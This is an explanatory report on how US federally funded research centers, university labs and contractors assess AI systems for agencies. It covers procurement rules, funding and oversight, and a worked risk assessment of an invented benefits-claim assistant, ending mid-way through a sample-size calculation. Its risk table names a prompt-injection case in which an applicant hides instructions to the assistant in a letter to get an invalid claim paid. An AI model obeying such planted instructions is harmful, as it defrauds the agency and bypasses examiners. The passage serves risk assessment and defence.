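# AI Assurance Work at Federally Funded Research Centers and Government Contractors

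## The organizations, their legal types and what AI assurance means

US government agencies often ask outside organizations to test AI systems before the agencies use them, or to advise on AI policy. These organizations include MITRE, a nonprofit company based in Virginia; the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory; the Department of Energy's national laboratories; and commercial contractors. Much of this work is called AI assurance, which means finding, assessing and managing the risks of an AI system over its life so that people have justified confidence in it.

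In 2020 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Defense Department office that brings commercial technology into the military, started a program to use AI in medical diagnosis. It later tested an "augmented reality microscope" with the Department of Veterans Affairs, Google and the optics company Jenoptik. A pathologist examines a tissue sample as usual while software marks the areas it classifies as cancer. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *AI-Enabled Microscopes Demonstrate the Potential for More Timely and Accurate Cancer Detection* (2023), pathologists at ten military and veterans' hospitals had used the AI tools in a study, and thirteen of the microscopes were in use for further tests. The pathologist still makes the diagnosis, but a wrong or missing mark could sway it, which raises the question of whether hospitals should use the microscope.

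The software had done very well on scanned slides, with a slide-level AUC of 99 percent. (The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that the model scores a random slide with cancer above a random slide without it.) A Defense Department team also published an independent assessment of the first model on the microscope, which looks for breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. The Defense Innovation Unit claimed only that the findings gave "a degree of assurance", which is about as much as such numbers can support. They don't show how well the model works on slides that another hospital has stained differently, whether a tired pathologist stops looking where the software has marked nothing, or who would notice if an update made it worse. Agencies bring questions like these to outside assessors. *AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024) lists an augmented reality microscope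 among five pilot cases on which MITRE tried out a general method for answering them. The other cases include a hospital robot and a biometric system.

### What AI assurance means

The term "AI assurance" comes from software assurance and quality assurance. Robbins and colleagues define it as the process of discovering, assessing and managing risk throughout a system's life so that the system benefits the people with a stake in it. The *Glossary of Terms* from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, instead defines assurance as the result of a set of practices that give "justified confidence" that a system works in its context in a trustworthy way and as claimed. The difference matters because an agency can complete every step of a process and still lack good grounds for confidence.

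A third version comes from inside the Defense Department (which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025). *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and Teague, 2025) builds assurance around explicit claims, with the aim of sufficient confidence that a system will meet its goals without unacceptable risk. Kapusta works at MITRE, and Jin and Teague work at the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The definition is useful because its wording makes clear that "sufficient" and "unacceptable" are judgments. A tester can measure how often the microscope misses a tumor, but someone responsible for patients has to decide what miss rate is acceptable.

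Organizations agree on little of the vocabulary beyond this. In *The AI Assurance Landscape*, Ward, Stanley and colleagues (2024) tried to combine about 50 assurance documents from governments, companies and other bodies into one list for MITRE, and ended with 11 categories and 66 more specific needs. In many cases the source documents contradicted one another on what a term meant or didn't define it. "Transparent" fits so many purposes that it appears under at least six of the categories, including privacy, equity and accountability. Two assessors can therefore both call a system reliable after testing different things. Ward and colleagues also list freedom from vulnerabilities throughout a system's life as a generally accepted goal. No amount of testing could establish that, and Robbins and colleagues ask only that assessors record the remaining risk, which some users may still find too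 high.

Assurance always concerns a particular system in a particular use. MITRE's *AI Assurance* (2024), a short edition of the paper by Robbins and colleagues, rejects the attempt to assure AI in general as neither very useful nor even feasible. This focus is the main difference between assurance and model evaluation, which measures what a model can do, usually on a fixed set of tasks. For instance, MITRE and the Federal Aviation Administration introduced a benchmark that tests language models on aerospace tasks. An aviation office can use the scores to choose which models to consider, but the scores don't show what will happen once its own staff rely on one, with their own data and under time pressure. Evaluators are trying to narrow this gap. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and OpenAI Recommend Ways To Evaluate Large Language Models* describes a paper in which the university's Software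 Engineering Institute and OpenAI called for testing language models for cybersecurity on real and complex scenarios.

Red teaming is testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave. MITRE's guide treats it mostly as a security exercise in which a team studies the system, plans an attack based on what real adversaries do, carries it out and then works with the defenders on repairs. Red teaming is good at finding failures, but when it finds none, assessors have to judge whether it is more likely that the system is sound or that the attackers were weak. Defense officials use a broader term, test and evaluation (T&E), for measuring whether a system meets its requirements and works in use. In the scheme of Robbins and colleagues, assessors use T&E to quantify risks they have already identified.

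Certification is a decision made by whoever has the authority to certify. In MITRE's example of a company whose drones fly with the help of AI, the developers and testers collect evidence from engineering reviews, simulations and flight tests, and the regulator decides whether to certify the system. Aviation has long-standing guidelines for conventional software, but MITRE says the AI components need new ones. Until those are written, the regulator has no requirements to certify the AI components against. NTIA uses a separate term, audit, for evaluating performance or process against transparent criteria. A company may audit itself, hire someone to do it, or submit to an audit by a third party.

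Policy advice concerns rules rather than individual systems. In April 2024, MITRE answered a White House budget office request for views on how agencies should buy AI (MITRE, 2024). MITRE can therefore both advise on the buying rules and test the AI that agencies buy under them.

Few methods cover all of assurance as defined here. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues observe in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) that few existing resources for evaluating AI address both how people design, build and deploy a system and the outcomes it produces.

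### Four types of organization

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a research center that a contractor runs for a sponsoring agency under special federal procurement rules. The sponsor establishes the center, funds it and reviews it. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a report for Congress, explains the bargain: the center gets unusual access to government and company data, and in return it must stay free of organizational conflicts of interest and may not use that access to compete with private firms. (An organizational conflict of interest is a situation in which a contractor's other business could bias its work or give it an unfair advantage.)

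An FFRDC is distinct from the contractor that runs it, though people often confuse the two. MITRE is a company that runs six FFRDCs. The best known is the National Security Engineering Center, for the Defense Department; the others serve aviation, homeland security, health insurance, cybersecurity, and a group of civilian agencies that includes the Internal Revenue Service. RAND, a nonprofit research organization, runs four, three for defense sponsors and one for the Department of Homeland Security. It also does work outside them, some of it with philanthropic money. Universities and for-profit companies run other FFRDCs. For example, a subsidiary of Honeywell operates Sandia National Laboratories, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026). The Defense Department lets only universities and other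 nonprofits run the centers it sponsors.

FFRDCs fall into three categories, which the Defense Department devised and the National Science Foundation adopted.

- Research and development laboratories, 26 of the 41 centers, develop and prototype new technology. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University is one.
- Study and analysis centers, of which there are 10, give agencies independent analysis and advice on policy and strategy. All four of RAND's centers belong here, among them Project Air Force.
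- Systems engineering and integration centers help an agency to specify complex systems, choose between designs and check that the result performs as required. There are only five, and MITRE runs four of them, including the National Security Engineering Center.

The last category's definition comes closest to AI assurance because it includes testing and verifying performance. This partly explains why MITRE appears so often in this field. But the categories only loosely indicate what a center does. MITRE runs both an aviation center classified as a research laboratory and a health center classified as a study and analysis center.

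A university affiliated research center (UARC) is a university unit with a long-term Defense Department relationship and more freedom than an FFRDC to compete for work. There are 15, and each has a military service or another part of the department as its primary sponsor. Each also has core competencies, which are areas of expertise it must maintain for the department's benefit. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory is a UARC sponsored by the Navy. It used to be an FFRDC, which may be why people still describe it as one. The laboratory's *About APL* (2025) lists the test and evaluation of strategic systems among its core competencies. Its main contract with the Navy limits its freedom to compete, and the laboratory reports that it follows strict noncompete policies.

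The Department of Energy sponsors the national laboratories. All of them are FFRDCs except the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which federal employees run. The two categories overlap almost completely at that department, but few FFRDCs elsewhere are national laboratories. Because of their background in nuclear weapons, biology and computing, some of the laboratories test whether frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability) could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

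Commercial contractors have no sponsor and no special status. They compete for contracts, and agencies then assign them work through task orders, each of which sets the budget and deliverables for one piece of work. These companies may also build or sell AI systems, and the FFRDC rules are meant to keep advisers separate from that business. The separation is incomplete because the bar on competing applies to the center but not to its parent company. For example, a subsidiary of Leidos, a large government contractor, runs the Frederick National Laboratory for Cancer Research, an FFRDC, while Leidos itself still bids for federal work.

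Agencies sometimes rely on other parts of the government to test AI instead of outside organizations. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports an arrangement between the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI was to help test AI systems before agencies used them.

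### Origins

The model goes back to the Second World War, when the government needed scientists quickly and civil-service rules on pay and hiring made them hard to recruit. Contractors did not have to follow those rules. Los Alamos and Oak Ridge grew out of the atomic bomb project, and the Applied Physics Laboratory dates from 1942. After the war, officials wanted to keep the talent together. MITRE's primer *FFRDCs* lists RAND, which the Air Force created in 1947, as the first FFRDC. The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers* dates the Center for Naval Analyses to 1942, so which came first depends on whether one counts wartime groups that later became FFRDCs. Lincoln Laboratory, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, opened in 1951 as successor to the university's wartime Radiation Laboratory, although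 Gallo places it among the wartime foundations.

Until 1967 the government called these bodies "federal contract research centers". That November, the Federal Council for Science and Technology, which coordinated research across agencies, gave them their present name and a set of criteria. A center had to get at least 70 percent of its funding from the federal government, usually from one agency, and expect the relationship to last about five years or more. According to the general notes to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers*, the category also excluded organizations whose main business was routine quality control and testing, a condition directly relevant to AI. The number of centers peaked at 74 in 1969. In 1984 the Office of Federal Procurement Policy revised the criteria in a policy letter, and in 1990 the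 government wrote the letter's principles into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal buying.

Under the current rule, an FFRDC must meet a long-term research or development need that agency staff and ordinary contractors cannot meet as effectively. AI assurance fits that description for now because much of the method is still unsettled. If testing an agency's chatbot becomes a standard service, it will be harder to justify having an FFRDC do it.

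Every year since 1993 Congress has also forbidden the Defense Department to establish new FFRDCs. The newest of its ten date from 1984, so the department has had to fit its AI work into centers set up for other purposes. The ban does not cover UARCs, and in 2023 the department added one at Howard University, sponsored by the Air Force, for research on tactical autonomy.

### Numbers and money

As of February 2026, 12 agencies sponsored 41 FFRDCs. The Department of Energy sponsored 16 and the Defense Department 10. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025* reports that the centers spent $31.8 billion on research in fiscal 2025, 98.4 percent of it federal money. Spending rose slightly from the year before in current dollars but fell about 2.4 percent after inflation, according to the same agency's figures.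 Sandia spent the most, $4.7 billion, followed by Los Alamos with $4.1 billion. Twelve centers accounted for four fifths of the total.

UARCs are a smaller group, and most of their federal research and development money goes to the Applied Physics Laboratory. Agencies committed $2.18 billion to all UARCs in fiscal 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal obligations to University Affiliated Research Centers for research and experimental development*. The laboratory received $1.29 billion of that, nearly a third of it from NASA.

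These totals cover all research, from nuclear weapons to telescopes, and no official series isolates AI assurance work. The annual survey of FFRDCs records funding sources, whether the research was basic or applied, and spending on salaries and equipment, but has no category for AI testing. The overall figure also depends on what each center counts as research. Idaho National Laboratory changed what it counts in fiscal 2024, which contributed to a rise of $964 million in its reported total. Headcounts are also a poor proxy. MITRE reported more than 800 data scientists and AI engineers in 2024, without separating those who assess AI systems from those who build or use them.

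The table lists the main organizations. Its figures for FFRDCs come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federally financed R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers*, added together where one contractor runs several centers. They count only federal money, so the figures for Sandia and Los Alamos are a little lower than those given above. RAND's four centers together spend about a twentieth of what Sandia does, mostly because analysis costs much less than running laboratories.

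| Organization | Legal type | Sponsor | Federal research money, fiscal 2025 | Kind of AI work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | Nonprofit company that runs six FFRDCs | Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, NIST, and a group led by the Treasury | $2.25 billion | Assurance of agency systems, benchmarks, red teaming, policy advice |
| RAND | Nonprofit organization that runs four FFRDCs | Defense (three centers), Homeland Security (one) | $236 million | Policy and strategy analysis |
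| Software Engineering Institute | FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University | Defense | $157 million | Evaluation of language models for cybersecurity |
| Applied Physics Laboratory | UARC at Johns Hopkins University | Navy | $1.29 billion (fiscal 2024 commitments) | Test and evaluation of military systems |
| Sandia, Los Alamos and other national laboratories | FFRDCs, with one exception | Energy | Sandia $4.6 billion, Los Alamos $4.0 billion | Tests of frontier models for weapons and cyber risks |
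| Commercial contractors | Profit-making companies | None | No official total | Building, installing and testing systems under contract |

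## How an agency places assurance work and who sets the question

Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs wants to know whether a chatbot gives veterans correct answers about their benefits. The department co-sponsors the Center for Enterprise Modernization, an FFRDC that MITRE runs, so it can send the question there without holding a competition. The General Services Administration doesn't sponsor an FFRDC, so for the same test it would need a sponsor's permission to use one or have to go to another kind of organization.

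### From a need to a published result

Agency staff first describe what they need and choose a route. If they choose an FFRDC, they must check that the job fits the center's purpose, mission, scope or special competency. Part 35 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), whose current text is in *FAR Overhaul*, sets this requirement. A chatbot test would fit easily at a center devoted to modernizing civilian agencies but badly at a nuclear weapons laboratory, unless the test was meant to find out whether the chatbot could help someone build such a weapon.

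In the Defense Department, the primary sponsor must approve all of an FFRDC's work before it goes on contract. According to Gallo, a UARC's sponsoring service or agency oversees policy and contracts but doesn't approve every job in this way. An agency that wants to use an FFRDC it doesn't sponsor must also document the question of competition with private industry and, where required, write a formal finding under the Economy Act, which lets one agency pay another for work. Many agencies still use other agencies' FFRDCs. In fiscal 2025, FFRDCs spent $6.4 million from GSA and $2,000 from the Consumer Product Safety Commission on research, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *FFRDC Research and Development Expenditures* (2026).

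The agency then issues a task order. A sponsoring agreement doesn't order any particular piece of work; MITRE's *FFRDCs—A Primer* describes it as an operating charter, under which the center receives assignments through ordinary contracts and tasking statements. The task order turns a general worry into something assessors can measure. If it calls for the share of 500 common questions the chatbot answers correctly, assessors will measure that, but they may never learn whether veterans act on the wrong answers because nobody has paid them to study it.

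Research contracts must require scientific and technical reports as a permanent record of the work. Under the regulation, agencies are also to share results with the rest of government and the private sector, and reports are to go to the National Technical Information Service, a federal clearinghouse. But contracting officers must also follow their own agency's rules on national security and data protection, which give the agency ample grounds for withholding a report. An FFRDC must disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor but has no matching duty to the public.

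### The routes compared

An agency with access to a suitable FFRDC or UARC can usually start work there without a competition. UARCs typically receive more than $6 million a year from their sponsors this way, and education must be part of their mission.

A competed contract takes more preparation. Contracting officers first approach organizations with the right technical qualifications, and bidders have to explain their approach, identify the technical uncertainties and propose ways to resolve them. Price matters but usually doesn't decide the award. This process suits AI assurance fairly well because two bidders may have quite different ideas about how to test the same system, and the agency can learn from the bids before it pays for any testing.

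An agency can also use a looser form of competition, the broad agency announcement, in which it describes an area of interest and researchers propose their own projects. Expert reviewers judge each proposal on its merits without having to rank it against the others. An agency could use an announcement to fund new methods for testing chatbots, but not to buy a test of its own chatbot, because the procedure excludes development work tied to a specific system.

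Under the FAR, agencies use contracts for work that directly benefits the government, and grants or cooperative agreements when the main purpose is to support research for some other public purpose. A cooperative research and development agreement is different from a cooperative agreement. It lets a federal laboratory work with an outside partner and contribute people and equipment, but the laboratory cannot pay the partner. This arrangement can suit an AI company that wants government specialists to examine its model, though it gives the company a say in what they examine.

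| Route | Competition for each job | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing FFRDC | No | Privileged access to data and a long working relationship | Work must fit the mission; defense centers have a spending cap |
| UARC | Usually not for the sponsor's core work | University expertise and long defense experience | Its sponsor and core competencies are in defense |
| Competed contract | Yes | A choice of methods, teams and prices | More preparation, and bidders may have conflicts of interest |
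| Cooperative research and development agreement | Usually no | Access to a partner's technology and staff | No federal payment to the partner, who helps to set the agenda |
| New FFRDC | No, once an operator is in place | Staff and mission chosen for the need | About 18 months to establish, and a need for steady funding |

### The rule for FFRDCs

The FFRDC rule was long at FAR 35.017, and most writing about the centers still cites that number. In April 2025 an executive order called for a simpler regulation, and a GSA memorandum explains that the drafters set out to remove language that no statute requires. Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 35 Crosswalk*, a law firm's comparison of the two versions, traces the old section to a new Subpart 35.4. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35*, an instruction to depart from the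 codified regulation, has required the department's contracting officers to use the new text since February 1, 2026. Formal rulemaking has not yet taken place, so the old wording can remain in the official code while agencies use the new text.

The rewrite kept the basic bargain of privileged access in return for independence. The access covers data as well as government employees, facilities and equipment.

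The sponsoring agreement must bar the center from competing for contracts, except contracts to operate an FFRDC. The center may answer an agency's request for information about its capabilities unless the sponsor objects. It may work for other agencies if the private sector cannot supply what they need.

An agreement lasts at most five years, and the sponsor can renew it for up to five more after a comprehensive review. Reviewers ask whether the need still exists, whether anyone else could meet it, whether the center has been efficient, and whether it has kept its objectivity and expertise. The agency head makes the final decision.

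MITRE considers the ban on competing the sharpest difference between FFRDCs and commercial contractors. The ban is an advantage in AI work because a center with no model to sell has no commercial reason to fail a rival's. But it does little to reduce a center's incentive to avoid embarrassing a sponsor that provides most of its income, and the agency that reviews the center's objectivity also receives its advice.

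### The ceiling on defense centers

Congress sets a dollar limit on how much work the Defense Department can give its FFRDCs each year. People usually call it a ceiling on staff years of technical effort, where a staff year is one person's full-time work for a year. For fiscal 2026, Congress allowed no more than $2,886.3 million for the centers' professional technical staff costs, of which study and analysis centers could receive at most $461.3 million. The limit took effect with the appropriations law, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) dates to February 3, 2026. The department must separately tell Congress how many staff years it plans to allocate to each center and program.

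A draft fiscal 2027 bill from the House Appropriations Committee (2026) would raise both figures by 5 percent, to $3,030.6 million and $484.4 million, and keep the ban on new Defense Department FFRDCs.

The ceiling excludes work for other agencies and staff years that the national and military intelligence programs pay for. The ten defense centers spent about $5.2 billion on research in fiscal 2025, well above the staff limit, partly because that total includes equipment and other costs. Still, defense officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, that demand far exceeded the limit and that they had to postpone some projects to later years. An AI test has to compete for the same staff time as work on satellites or radar, and if it comes a year late, the agency may already have replaced the model.

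### Who picks the research question

The sponsor usually sets the question because it pays for the work. Federal money made up more than 99 percent of research spending at MITRE's National Security Engineering Center in fiscal 2025. Experts convened by the Institute for Defense Analyses, which runs three FFRDCs, thought the best sponsors set the objectives and let the laboratory decide how to meet them. In an AI assessment, the agency would then decide which system to test and what counts as a problem, and the assessors would choose the test cases and statistical methods.

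The division is less clear in practice. An FFRDC can help with tasks that come close to government decision-making, such as drafting policy documents, planning purchases and evaluating bids. After years of this, its staff may know the agency's systems better than some of the officials who nominally direct them. They can suggest a question, help write the requirement and later receive the task order. This is often how an agency learns of a risk it hadn't considered, but the FFRDC may also benefit when it recommends more testing.

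Some questions are unlikely to arise by this route. For example, an agency that has already bought a chatbot has much more reason to ask how to make it safer than whether it should have bought one.

Discretionary research money is the main exception. Federal law sets aside between 5 and 7 percent of the Energy Department's national security funding at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia for laboratory-directed research and development, which funds projects that the laboratories propose themselves. The three laboratories spent $8.6 billion of Energy Department research money in fiscal 2025. Between 5 and 7 percent of that would be about $430 million to $600 million, but this is only a rough guide to scale because the law applies the percentages to a different base. Livermore has used such money to train machine-learning models that combine fusion simulations with experimental results.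 That project used AI to do physics, but staff could also propose studies of how AI systems fail before any agency asks for them.

MITRE has its own program, which it calls independent research and development. Centers may also have some discretion over their fees, which are payments above cost, and the earnings they retain. However, the sponsoring agreement must include a plan for retained earnings, and Congress forbids defense centers to use fees for several purposes, including constructing new buildings away from military bases and absorbing contract overruns.

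### What $20 million buys

In December 2025 NIST announced a $20 million agreement with MITRE for two AI centers, one for manufacturing and the other for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. MITRE already ran NIST's only FFRDC, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which spent $29.6 million on research in fiscal 2025. The agreement is worth about two thirds of that center's research spending for the year.

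According to the federal survey, FFRDCs employed the equivalent of 37,690 full-time researchers in fiscal 2025, so their $31.83 billion of research spending comes to about $845,000 per researcher. At that rate, $20 million pays for roughly 24 researcher-years. The $845,000 covers the researcher's salary, technicians and support staff (who together slightly outnumber the researchers), equipment, materials and overhead.

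The estimate assumes that the two AI centers will cost about as much per researcher as the average FFRDC. They will probably cost less, because the average includes nuclear weapons and space laboratories with very expensive equipment. The Software Engineering Institute is a closer match. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* puts its staff at about 700 and its annual budget at about $130 million, which comes to $186,000 per employee. At that rate, $20 million would pay for about 108 staff-years. If half of those were researchers, as in the survey, the agreement would pay for about 53 researcher-years.

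The money would plausibly pay for about 24 to 53 researcher-years, before allowing for rising prices or large computing bills. Over three years, that is 8 to 18 researchers at a time, divided between two centers. That is enough people to examine particular systems closely and develop some methods, but very few for two fields as broad as manufacturing and critical infrastructure.

### Complaints in Congress

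Members of Congress have worried about FFRDCs for decades, at first mostly about their growth and cost. Gallo traces the later arguments, many of which concern competition. A 1984 law requires open competition for most federal purchases but exempts work at FFRDCs. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, said in 1997 that the lack of competition for much of this work was unjustified. The Professional Services Council, a trade association of government contractors, has argued that private firms do systems engineering at least as well, and that a 2009 law on weapons buying produced many firms free of conflicts of interest. The council's members would get the work, but a panel of business leaders who advise the Pentagon agreed in 2016 that companies could now provide most of the technical services once available only from FFRDCs.

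The same panel saw good reasons to keep using the centers for jobs that involve conflicts of interest, confidential information about competitors or long institutional knowledge. Some AI assurance work clearly qualifies, since few AI companies would want a rival's testers to see their unreleased models. The critics have the stronger case on routine work, such as checking the accuracy of an agency chatbot.

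A related complaint is mission creep, in which a center founded for one purpose drifts into new subjects or takes on new customers. In 1995 an Energy Department task force warned the national laboratories against moving into fields that others already served well. The department now requires an in-depth review when outside work at one of its Office of Science laboratories exceeds 20 percent of the operating budget. Mission creep is hard to judge in AI work because AI touches nearly every mission. A laboratory that tests models for nuclear risks is applying its existing expertise to a new technology, but it enters a commercial market if it then starts testing customer-service software.

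Another dispute is over whether to compete the contracts to run the centers. RAND has operated Project Air Force since 1946, and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has worked under the same contract since 1964. A federal commission argued in 2003 that competition imposes a discipline that oversight alone cannot. The Energy Department has since competed many of its laboratory contracts. It reported in 2009 that a competition took about 18 months of staff time and cost each bidder $3 million to $5 million, and that most new contractors performed no better than the old ones. In 2018 it replaced the operator of Los Alamos over health and safety problems, but the winning partnership included the University of California, which had been part of the previous management team.

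Of these complaints, weak oversight may be the most serious for AI. In 1992 a Senate subcommittee described a patchwork of cost and auditing controls that had contributed to the waste of millions of dollars. GAO reported in 2022 that the Pentagon office responsible for the FFRDC program lacked annual access to information on the centers' performance. Two years later it found that the Department of Homeland Security was judging its centers partly on incomplete user surveys. Others think the government supervises too much. In 2013 three think tanks from across the political spectrum complained that hundreds of Energy Department employees were managing laboratory research by proxy, adding cost and delay.

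Both criticisms can be true, since an agency can check every travel request and still not know whether the research is any good. Officials have to understand the test as well as the budget to judge an AI assessment. Many agencies hire outside assessors because they lack that expertise.

### The proposed National AI Laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit policy group, wants the Commerce Department to found a new FFRDC for AI, called the National AI Laboratory. It would develop ways to measure AI models, support international standards, look for security risks and advise on export controls. A prototype would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The full laboratory would be comparable to the Software Engineering Institute, which has a budget of about $130 million. That is more than the $102 million of Commerce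 Department money that all FFRDCs together spent on research in fiscal 2025.

Commerce would have to meet the general conditions for founding an FFRDC, but the ban on new Defense Department centers wouldn't stop it. Neither would a separate law that requires the Defense and Homeland Security departments and NASA to report to Congress and wait 60 days before spending defense money on a newer FFRDC.

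The hardest requirement is to show that existing sources cannot meet the need effectively. The group points out that the Software Engineering Institute serves mainly defense, that the existing NIST center concentrates on cybersecurity, and that companies do not act for the public. This is a fair argument for more capacity, but it doesn't prove that Commerce needs a new institution. The group suggests that nonprofits devoted to AI measurement could run the laboratory. If they can, Commerce would have to explain why it couldn't simply contract with them. NIST's agreement with MITRE also shows that the department can start new AI centers without founding an FFRDC.

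Commerce must also have enough expertise of its own to evaluate the laboratory's work. The proposal sensibly assigns this job to NIST's AI testing center, then called CAISI and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). But the main reason for the new laboratory is that federal hiring rules and pay make it hard for Commerce to recruit AI experts, and the department would still need to keep enough of them to supervise a larger, better-paid outside group. Reviewing research takes fewer people than doing it, so this looks achievable if CAISSI keeps its best staff.

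The rule calls for reasonable continuity of funding, which may depend on Congress, according to the proposal. The operator would have to be free of organizational conflicts of interest while working closely with AI companies on standards. A contractor that also sold evaluations to those companies would have trouble qualifying. The laboratory's mission would also need clear limits to separate it from the existing cybersecurity center and to show which work belongs with private firms.

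The procedural steps are easier. The proposal includes three public notices over at least 90 days, as the older regulation required, but the rewritten regulation requires at least one, published 90 days or more before the contract action. Commerce would also have to notify the White House science office, set up cost controls and get the Secretary's approval. For its cybersecurity center, NIST published the first notice in April 2013 and awarded MITRE the contract 17 months later. The Federation of American Scientists expects a similar timetable for the AI laboratory.

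## How MITRE assesses an AI system for a civilian agency

MITRE's published method has four steps: discover what needs assuring, characterize and rank the risks, evaluate them, and manage them. Robbins and colleagues at MITRE advise an agency to finish all four before it puts a system into use, and to repeat them until the agency has the level of assurance it wants. Their paper shares an author with the Defense Department framework by Kapusta and colleagues.

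In this invented example, a benefits agency receives 200,000 disability claims a year and wants to use a vendor's AI assistant to summarize them. The assistant reads each form and the attached medical letters, then writes a one-page summary stating whether the claimant meets each legal condition. A human examiner reads the summary and grants or denies the claim. The agency asks MITRE whether the assistant is good enough to use.

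### Discovering what needs assuring

The work starts with an interview. *Risk Discovery Protocol for AI Assurance (v1.0)* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) provides the script. Whoever came to MITRE with the concern is interviewed, and also answers some questions by email and sends documents beforehand. The interview takes at least two sittings, ideally three, so the assessors have time to digest the answers.

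The assessors ask what problem the system should solve, how it works step by step, where people handle its output, and what should happen if everything goes right. They repeat each answer in the interviewee's own words to catch misunderstandings. In the benefits example, they would learn that examiners see the summary before the medical letters, so a wrong summary can more easily mislead them.

Next they ask what worries the interviewee, and why. They label each worry with one of seven reasons, which include direct observation, official policy, an order from a superior and tradition. If almost every worry is labeled "inferred", probably nobody has watched the system in use.

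The interviewee then matches these worries to MITRE's list of 11 assurance categories, and the assessors check the categories for anything missing. The assessors can also raise up to three similar past cases, if they have them. In October 2024 the case repository was still a plan, and Ward and colleagues expected staff to search it by hand or by simple categories until it held more than 25 cases.

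This step produces a description of the system, a list of needs with reasons, and the opening parts of an assurance plan, including a schedule, a budget and the names of the people responsible. The agency's main decision is what to include in the scope, and MITRE found in its pilots that AI problems can be hard to tell apart from ordinary compliance problems. For example, whether a blind examiner can use the assistant's screen is a question of accessibility law, and other tools handle it better. An agency can stop after this step, since the pilots suggested that the resulting report is useful by itself.

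### Ranking the risks

If the list has ten or more needs, the interviewee cuts it to about six before anyone rates them. This keeps the interview manageable, but the interviewee chooses what to cut by how worrying each need seems, so a serious risk that nobody worries about can be dropped before anyone has estimated its severity.

For each remaining need, the interviewee names the worst credible impact of leaving it unaddressed and rates its severity on a five-level scale, from negligible to multiple catastrophes. Likelihood also has five levels. When likelihood is counted per use, "moderate" means between one use in 10 and one in 100, "low" means between one in 100 and one in 1,000, and "very low" means anything rarer. A matrix from a NIST guide on risk assessment converts each pair of ratings into a risk level. The interviewee also states what risk level would be acceptable.

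The invented agency might answer as follows.

| Worst credible impact | Severity | Likelihood per claim | Risk | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The summary misstates a deciding fact and the examiner denies a valid claim | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| An applicant hides instructions to the assistant in a letter, and the agency pays an invalid claim | Moderate | Low | Low | Very low |
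| One claimant's medical details appear in another's summary | High | Very low | Low | Low |
| Clumsy summaries slow examiners down | Low | High | Low | Moderate |

Ward and colleagues suggest sorting the risks first by how far each exceeds the acceptable level. The wrongful denials and the hidden instructions both exceed it by one level, and the agency ranks wrongful denials first because that risk is higher. The interviewee then goes through the list again, imagining the system in regular use, since examiners may worry about different things than the project team does. All of this goes into the Priority Report, along with recommendations.

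Nobody has measured anything yet. The ratings are the interviewee's estimates, and the assessors only ask for reasons and sort out contradictions.

The interviewee may also count likelihood per year instead of per use, and this choice matters far more than the protocol suggests. Suppose the assistant causes one wrongful denial per 100 claims. Per use, that is on the edge of "low", which makes the risk low. Per year, it comes to 2,000 wrongful denials, and anything above 100 is "very high", which makes the risk high. The two scales agree only for a system that people use about 100 times a year, so a busy agency that counts per use will make its risks look much smaller.

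### Evaluating the risks

In the third step, the assessors test the system, using the ranked list and suitable data. Robbins and colleagues want the tests to cover the algorithm, its connections to other software, the people who use it and its performance in real conditions. For the assistant, that could mean running it on old claims, checking that summaries reach the right files, watching examiners work with it and trying it in one office.

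The agency's program office, which manages the purchase, chooses the testers. The testers should work independently of the vendor, but the vendor has to help them connect their instruments to the system. Examiners take part in any test that involves people.

The main decision is how rigorous to be. Early in development, a few examiners with a paper mock-up may reveal more than a statistical test would. Before a purchase, the agency needs quantitative results and testable requirements. "Summaries must be accurate" isn't testable until the agency has decided which facts count and how many errors it will tolerate. This step produces either a completed risk assessment or a decision to repeat the process.

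### How many claims to test

Robbins and colleagues leave the size of a test to each assessment, but assessors can calculate it with ordinary statistics once the agency has set a tolerable error rate. The ratings above imply such a rate, because with severity at "high", the matrix gives a low risk only if wrongful denials happen in fewer than one claim in 100. To be cautious, the assessors assume that examiners catch none of the assistant's mistakes, so the risk is low only if the assistant misstates a deciding fact in fewer than 1 percent of claims.

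Call the true error rate p, and suppose the assessors draw n claims independently and at random. Each claim has a chance of 1 − p of coming out right, so the chance that all n come out right is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the true rate is 1 percent or worse, a clean test has a probability of at most 0.99ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, the agency wants such a lucky result to happen no more than 5 percent of the time:

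0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln 0.99, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07

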